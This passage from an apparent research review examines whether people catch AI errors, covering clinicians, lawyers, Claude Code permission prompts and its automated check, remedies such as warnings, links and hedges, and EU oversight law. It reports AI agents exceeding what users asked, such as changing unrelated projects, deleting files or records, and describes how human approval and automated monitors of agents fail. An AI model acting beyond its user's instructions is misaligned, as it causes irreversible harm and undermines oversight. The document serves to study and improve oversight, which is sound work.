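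*Augmentation or erosion?* offers a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors in screening but not, so far, in open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can look at the spot a screening system flags, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The review presents this as a hypothesis, and not all the evidence fits. Autism is hard to diagnose and no image can confirm it, so if the hypothesis is right, wrong advice should greatly reduce accuracy. Yet in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with a correct AI suggestion and 40.0% with an incorrect one, a smaller gap than among even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study.

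Even an easy check catches errors only if someone does it. The radiologists had to look at each mammogram to do their job, whereas the lawyers could file a brief without opening any of the cases it cited. A first-year law student can look up a citation as well as a senior partner can, so a lawyer's expertise matters less here than whether anyone looked the citation up.

Other failures don't show up even when an expert checks every case carefully. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system meant to warn doctors when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its warnings were false. The doctors who used it saw one patient at a time, so none of them could add up the results.

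## Do people check an AI agent's actions before approving them?

A programmer working with an AI agent has less time to check its work than a lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot. The agent carries out a command as soon as the programmer approves it, whereas the lawyer can look up the citations at any time before filing.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how programmers work with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The programmer says what she wants, and the agent decides which commands to run. By default, it showed her a permission prompt before running a command or changing a file. She could approve the command, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask about such commands again.

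If an AI agent runs a command that deletes the wrong files, the harm is immediate, whereas a wrong answer is harmless until somebody acts on it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 failures, and in 60 of them people had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect.

The programmer also has to work out what the command will do and whether she wanted it done. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe someone who gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, then found that it had changed others too. The approval prompt may not give enough information to judge this. A request to run a setup script, for example, doesn't show what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80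 reports the agent's actions went through without individual approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex.

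People may check an agent's actions before approving them, but we can't tell from an approval rate alone, just as we can't tell from an acceptance rate whether people check chatbot answers. Anthropic also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful programmer would approve. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, since the agent may have improved or users may have changed which actions it asks about.

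The 97% approval rate also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off, which in effect approves everything.

Some of these users may be supervising in another way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though we can't tell from these figures whether they stepped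 in soon enough.

### One dangerous command in each session

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run that command, because only the text had changed.

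The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate AI model that reviews an agent's actions before they run. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The table combines the two sets of results.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

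The testers would have added little even alongside the automated check. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed.

A high block rate is useful only if the check lets ordinary work through, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment. In its March tests, an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Those cases were probably harder than the planted commands, because whether the agent's action was acceptable depended on what the user had meant.

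Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which approving harmless requests wears down people's attention. The prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare, could produce a similar decline. Another possible explanation is that more of the late commands went to careless testers, because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random.

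### How far to trust the 13.6%

With more than 1,000 testers, chance alone could move the result by only about two percentage points. The bigger doubts are about who ran the experiment and what the testers had at stake.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most subscribers, in place of permission prompts. It has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, and says that business users of the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, also say that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. But Cursor was launching its own automated check, so their claim is not independent support.

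The testers were not working on their own code, and nothing they approved could do damage, so some may have read the prompts less carefully than a programmer whose own files were at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a programmer hurrying to finish a project. People could therefore catch more or fewer of these commands in ordinary work than the testers did, but they would have to catch more than six times as many to match the automated check.

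Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Serious here means on the scale of deleting records from a live database.

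Users chose how to work rather than being assigned at random, and they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects. Anthropic recommends reviewing the agent's actions by hand for high-stakes changes to live systems. Using manual approval for riskier work would make it look worse even if it worked well.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 automated ones, six of each involved serious harm, and the systems flagged all twelve. If the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones in total, 6% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones would involve serious harm, even though the two ways of working were equally safe.

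### Evidence from independent researchers

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, mostly recruited through professional contacts and social media. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One person interviewed for the study complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

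More than three-quarters of survey respondents said they check more carefully when reviewing requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. If people reliably did this, Anthropic's testers should have caught far more than 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands. The testers may have been less careful because they had less at stake than people doing their own work, but the survey also relied on self-reports, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

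People did better in an experiment with short, plain-language requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people decided whether to allow each action. They refused about 60% of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

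A second group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. The table shows how often each group approved the unnecessary actions when the assistant asked.

| Unnecessary action | Asked about every action | Set rules first |
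|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

The right-hand column leaves out people whose rules had already determined the outcome, so the two columns cover slightly different kinds of people. But even when Yan counted the actions that the rules blocked automatically, the second group stopped only 40% of the unnecessary actions. Setting rules in advance did not help when most of the rules postponed the decision.

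The first group's 60% refusal rate isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan's participants saw unnecessary requests often and could understand them without technical knowledge. Approving one wasn't always a mistake, since a traveller might want the insurance. Nothing real was at risk in either study.

People also miss mistakes when they review an agent's finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills programming tasks and an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the tests provided. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

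In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the required tests, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. But a check aimed at the task's requirements produced evidence that exposed the fault in only 35 cases, so a record of clicks would overstate how well many of them checked.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

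Supervision sometimes helps. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people overseeing an agent that browsed the web were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. However, they paid less attention to the rest of the page and found the work mentally demanding.

### Plans or single commands?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan is easier to judge in some ways, because it appears before the work begins and the programmer can compare it with what she wanted without working out what each command does.

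The 39% still doesn't measure how often people catch bad plans, because a programmer may reject a plan after changing her mind or because she wants more detail, and nobody has graded the plans that users accepted. People may also reject plans more often because plans need changing more often.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an assistant built on an older AI model and six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Three of the assistant's six plans had flaws, and the researchers knew which ones. Depending on the task and on how much control people had, only 3% to 27% said they distrusted a flawed plan. Some participants could edit the plans, but on average their edits improved only one of the three flawed plans and made all three good ones worse.

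Reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. In one task, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the right result about 5% of the time when it worked alone and 23% of the time when people could step in along the way.

Approving every step takes a lot of time, though. Yan's participants averaged about eight seconds per request, so someone who received 200 requests a day would spend 26 minutes on them, and technical commands would probably take longer. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested a compromise in which an agent paused for checks at a few points chosen to save time overall. The 48 participants finished their tasks 13.5% faster with these pauses than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. The pauses let participants correct an early mistake before the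 agent had built on it.

The case for having people review plans and a few later checkpoints therefore rests more on the effort it saves than on proof that they review plans well. Checkpoints are probably most valuable before actions that the user can understand but can't undo. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether an action is reversible. Anthropic's automated mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without further review, because programmers can usually inspect and reverse those edits afterwards.

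Fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an automated check let eight harmless actions through, and people decided on the other ten, including all seven unnecessary ones. They approved 46% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18. They spent an average of about two minutes on their decisions, so the experiment can't show what happens when a programmer gets ten serious prompts in a day instead of 200 mostly trivial ones.

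## What makes people catch more errors?

Researchers have tested many remedies besides cutting the number of requests, including warning notices and cash. Most of these tests involved people judging a chatbot's answers rather than an agent's actions.

A remedy can raise the number of errors people catch just by making them more suspicious of every answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 5 of 100 answers wrong, and its user accepts 80% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones. A new warning lowers these rates to 60% and 90%. The user now catches one more error but also rejects about five more right answers. That might be a good trade for a pharmacist checking doses, but not for someone looking up film trivia. Judging a remedy therefore requires measuring its effect on both right and wrong answers, and many experiments measured only one.

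### Warnings and disclaimers

The simplest measure is a notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this wording on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had rejected. Those who saw the notice changed their minds in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

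The students ignored most of the advice with or without the notice, so the notice could not have made them much more sceptical. The estimate is also imprecise, and the notice could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. Each case was designed to fit both diagnoses, so the trial can't show whether the notice helps people tell good advice from bad.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this. They gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right half the time. One group saw the plain advice, and three others saw it with a remedy. The table shows how often people followed the advice on the logic questions when their first answer differed from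 it.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify the advice | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

The reminder was the only remedy that significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. It brought no such improvement for the jars, where people just moved their estimates less towards the advice. Bo and colleagues made several comparisons like this, so the one success could be due to chance. They also expect a fixed reminder to lose its effect as people get used to it.

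Other evidence on general warnings is mostly discouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to chatbots' mistakes and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of any remedy. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people about examples of medical advice from a chatbot. People were not consistently more or less likely to say they would get a second opinion when the advice came with a disclaimer, though the disclaimers varied in wording and the examples differed in other ways too.

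*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests two reasons a disclaimer might fail. People may stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer, and they may take the admission that an answer could be wrong as a sign of honesty.

Even a warning that people notice and believe may not change what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less and found it less objective, but they came away about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The estimated effect on their sense of being right was less than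 a tenth of a standard deviation. It could plausibly have been twice that, so a small benefit is still possible. Flattery may be harder to discount than a false fact, because it concerns how people see themselves.

Warnings seem more promising when they specify where errors are likely. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong. The descriptions helped them verify errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three tasks. For example, a saver who knows that a chatbot often gives last year's tax thresholds can check those and accept the rest. But somebody has to find out where the system fails and update the description whenever the company changes the model.

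### Links to sources

Links make checking easier because users don't have to find sources themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how much links help. They asked 308 Americans eight hard questions each, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water, and showed them a fictional chatbot's answer before they gave their own. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Each answer came with three links, a paragraph of explanation, both, or neither.

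| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With links | 73% | 68% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. When links were added, people accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones, which few remedies achieve. But chatbot answers usually include an explanation, and when the answer came with both links and an explanation, people accepted nearly as many wrong answers as when they saw only the answer.

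Most participants (189 of 308) never opened any of the links, while 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't.

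Links probably helped people catch more errors in this experiment than they would in everyday use, for two reasons. The linked pages were mostly accurate even when the chatbot's answer was wrong, whereas in real life a source may contain the same mistake. Some participants also said they took a lack of links as a warning sign and rejected those answers, which people can't do when every answer has links, as in a typical AI summary.

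Links to reputable sources can make people less inclined to check an AI answer. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers about the 2024 European elections. They varied several features of the answers at once to see which ones affected people's choices, a method called a conjoint experiment. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to say they would verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People were more inclined to verify an answer if they already doubted it.

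Knor and colleagues recorded people's intentions, and people often check less than they intend to. But participants had no obvious reason to pretend that a reputable source made them less careful. The results are consistent with those of the link experiment if links help the minority who open them and reassure many of the others.

A button that checks the answer for the user takes even less effort than a link. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested such a button with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. In the Penn State article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that people found the claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

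Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, which did not help. Others had a button that showed whether evidence backed the claim. Clicking it was optional for some and required for others before they could continue. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked, a far higher rate than for links in AI summaries. Only people who clicked came to trust the assistant less.

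When clicking was optional, the people who clicked may have already had doubts. Because the assistant was always wrong, Liao and Sundar could not test whether the button also made people reject true claims. Outside a laboratory, the button would need a reliable source of evidence independent of the chatbot.

### Having the chatbot express doubt

A standard disclaimer is the same under every answer, but a chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer, which makes people much less likely to rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages reported for individual phrases are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the differences are too large for that to matter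 much.

People listen when a chatbot expresses doubt, so what matters most is whether it hedges on the answers that are wrong. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. For most of the questions, a search engine with built-in AI suggested answers, half of which were wrong. In one group, some answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in another the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The hedges were a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

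People who saw first-person hedges answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for people who saw the same answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy to 68%, an improvement that could be due to chance. People with no AI scored 74%, so first-person hedges undid most of the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

When the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group rejected 52% of its hedged answers and 44% of its unhedged ones. When it was right, they accepted 89% of the hedged answers and 92% of the unhedged ones, so hedging made them only slightly more likely to reject a correct answer. Hedging also seemed to prompt some checking, since they reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But it made them less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid it.

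Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, recommends first-person hedges based on this experiment. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with their own users. The evidence for choosing first-person hedges over impersonal ones is not very strong, because the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

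Software can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer. In the car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, highlighting doubtful numbers doubled the share of people who chose correctly. The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested led people to follow wrong advice less often, but they seemed to follow right advice less often too, so it did not clearly help them tell the two apart. They also rated the chatbot as less accurate and less helpful.

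The difference may come from what the highlighting marked. A car's cargo space is one number, and getting it wrong leads to the wrong choice. An argument about a logic puzzle contains many words that the model could easily have swapped for others, so it gives each of them a low probability even when the reasoning is sound. A reader who doesn't know this may think a highlighted word is likely to be an error.

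### Explanations

An explanation doesn't necessarily help people spot a wrong answer, even though it gives them something to check. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they added an explanation to a chatbot's bare answer. The explanation also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the chatbot was wrong, 65% of people who saw only its answer would have asked one, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation.

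Explanations can still help users overall. In that experiment, they made people 11 percentage points more likely to accept right answers and 4.6 points more likely to accept wrong ones. At these rates, explanations would make people more accurate unless the chatbot was wrong more than about 70% of the time. But a company that relies on its staff to stop errors would see only the harm, because they would let more wrong answers through.

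Explanations occasionally expose an error. The fictional chatbot said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves in this way, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, and they may have been easier in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could point out contradictions to users.

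Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier than doing the task from scratch. They tested this with mazes and a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations helped when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's route easy to check. They did not help when the maze was easy, because people could check the route about as quickly without them. This would also explain why links did better than explanations in the 2025 experiment, since a link leads to evidence from outside the chatbot, while an explanation gives the reader more claims to check.

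Experts should be better able to use an explanation, because they can compare it with what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a scan and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

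Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning diagnosed 12.2 percentage points more cases correctly than those who worked alone. The gains from the other two formats (5.0 points for the plain diagnosis and 2.5 for the list) could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the AI's mistakes.

The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's. The ranges cover cases where the accompanying explanation was correct and cases where it was not.

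| | GPT-4's diagnosis right | GPT-4's diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning agreed with its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors. They did better overall partly because they accepted more right diagnoses, and partly because GPT-4 got 16 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning gave no significant advantage.

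The list of five conditions did much worse. A doctor who sees five named conditions may stop thinking of others, even if none of the five fits the patient well. But these comparisons rest on very few errors. GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with step-by-step reasoning. The errors also differed between formats, so those in some formats may simply have been harder to spot.

### Making people think first

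Cognitive forcing designs make people work on a problem before they can rely on the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these designs on decisions about nutrition. People had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. People using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help least.

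Answering a question before seeing the AI's advice is only a limited safeguard. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered alone first and could earn a bonus for being right. People who then saw plain advice still followed it 56% of the time when it was wrong and contradicted their own answer.

One remedy in that experiment left people more of the work to do after they got the advice. On the logic questions, GPT-4o argued for an answer without naming it, and people followed wrong advice less often. They also followed right advice less often, but that drop was small enough to be due to chance. For the jars, GPT-4o set out a calculation but left the last step to the reader. The share of people who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Many people apparently skipped the sum and kept their own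 estimate. Those who got the unfinished calculation also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer.

Making doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see an AI's advice may protect them from wrong advice, but it may also stop them benefiting from right advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions made doctors more accurate if they came before the doctor had formed a first hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards.

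### Pay, feedback and training

Payment and feedback together had one of the largest effects of any remedy. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, the combination led people to reject about twice as many wrong answers, but no more right ones. Payment alone had a smaller effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, where it raised accuracy mainly among people who had AI.

In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned from feedback alone to distrust a chatbot that was always wrong, but rare errors are harder to learn from. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, someone who finds out whether 50 of its answers were right has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes. She would then come to trust the chatbot. That trust would usually be justified, but it wouldn't help her catch the next error.

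Both remedies also need someone who knows the right answers. Researchers do, but a saver asking an AI about her tax allowance has nobody to pay her for doubting a wrong figure. An employer could plant errors and reward staff for catching them.

Training has a mixed record. When Skitka explained to students how automation misleads people, they made fewer errors of commission but not fewer errors of omission. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce overreliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Even 20 hours of training did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from ChatGPT's errors.

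Nearly all the experiments took place in a single session, so it is largely unknown how long these effects last. Some remedies could become more effective with use, as people learn what a highlighted word or a hedge means. A notice that never changes is more likely to become less effective as people keep seeing it. Payment may work only while it continues.

### The remedies compared

Each arrow in the table shows how the share of answers people accepted changed when researchers added the remedy. The experiments used different questions and error rates, so the sizes of the changes in different rows aren't exactly comparable.

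| Remedy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Cost to the user | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 56% → 44% in one logic task; little or no effect elsewhere | No clear change | Almost none | Several experiments, mostly disappointing |
| Description of where the AI fails | Fewer | Unclear | Reading the description | Promising, but few studies |
| Links to sources | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | 11 to 30 seconds a question | One good experiment, with mostly accurate sources; another found no increase in intentions to check |
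| Button that checks the answer | Fewer among people who clicked | Not tested | One click | One experiment, in which the AI was always wrong |
| First-person hedge | 56% → 48% | 92% → 89% | Less wish to use the system | One experiment, with hedges that were a poor guide to errors |
| Highlighting doubtful words | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% (could be chance) | More time; lower opinion of the AI | Two experiments with different results |
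| Explanation | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% | More to read | Good evidence that it raises acceptance of both |
| Step-by-step reasoning, for radiologists | 25–31% → 30% | 81–90% → 91–94% | Three times as much to read | One experiment with few wrong diagnoses |
| Implying the answer without stating it | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% (could be chance); larger fall for the jars | Up to twice the time | One experiment with two tasks |
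| Deciding before seeing the advice, or having to wait or ask for it | Fewer | Unclear | Extra effort, which people dislike | Moderate |
| Payment and feedback together | 80% → 58% | Slightly more | None, but someone must know the answers | One experiment that can't separate the two |
| Training | 64% → 43% in a flight simulator; no drop after a short AI lesson | Unclear | Minutes to days | Mixed |

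## What do laws and product rules assume about human checking?

Lawmakers and companies already rely on some of these remedies, especially warnings and training, in rules that depend on a person to prevent harm from an AI system. The EU's AI Act requires that someone be able to catch errors. Under European data protection law, the test is whether a person really took part in a decision, and under American medical law, it is whether a doctor could review the software's reasoning. None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch.

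### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI built into products such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. A general chatbot answering a question about savings would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned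 a cognitive bias.

A provider can meet these duties by making checks possible. With one exception, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to check a particular output. Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties fits the causes of the bias badly. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each overseer handles and what other work they do.

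These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026 (National Law Review).

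Knowing about automation bias does not reliably prevent it, since explaining it to Skitka's students reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to tell overseers that the bias exists. They argue that, because Article 14 says oversight must be effective, it should instead require measures that make the bias less likely. Some of these measures, such as giving each overseer fewer cases, would not raise awareness of the bias. They also warn that overseers could overcorrect and reject too many good outputs.

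Proving that a company broke the rule would be difficult. One wrong decision doesn't show automation bias, since people make mistakes for other reasons, and in some cases people disagree about which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that considers a hiring system fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. An employer that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview would miss that standard, with a ratio of 75%, but might still reasonably think the process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check time stamps for signs that overseers weren't paying attention.

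The exception in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from physical features such as their faces. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each independently caught half of the false matches, together they would catch 75%. They would catch fewer if the same lookalikes fooled both. EU or national law can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, although false matches can do great harm in these areas.

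Human review can also help keep a system out of the high-risk category. One exemption requires that the system not be meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may undermine this review, and the duties in Article 14 would not apply because the system would no longer count as high-risk.

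### When has a person really decided?

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or that the person has agreed to. A company can avoid Article 22 by having an employee take part in the decision, so courts have had to work out how much the employee must do.

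In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that, according to Uber, its software detected possible fraud and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal rules required them to look at facts beyond what the software had found. The court found that three of the decisions had been solely automated, because Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome and there was no evidence that it had heard the drivers' side. It accepted that a person had been involved in the fourth, because Uber had interviewed that driver before deciding. According to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), the court considered the other reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act".

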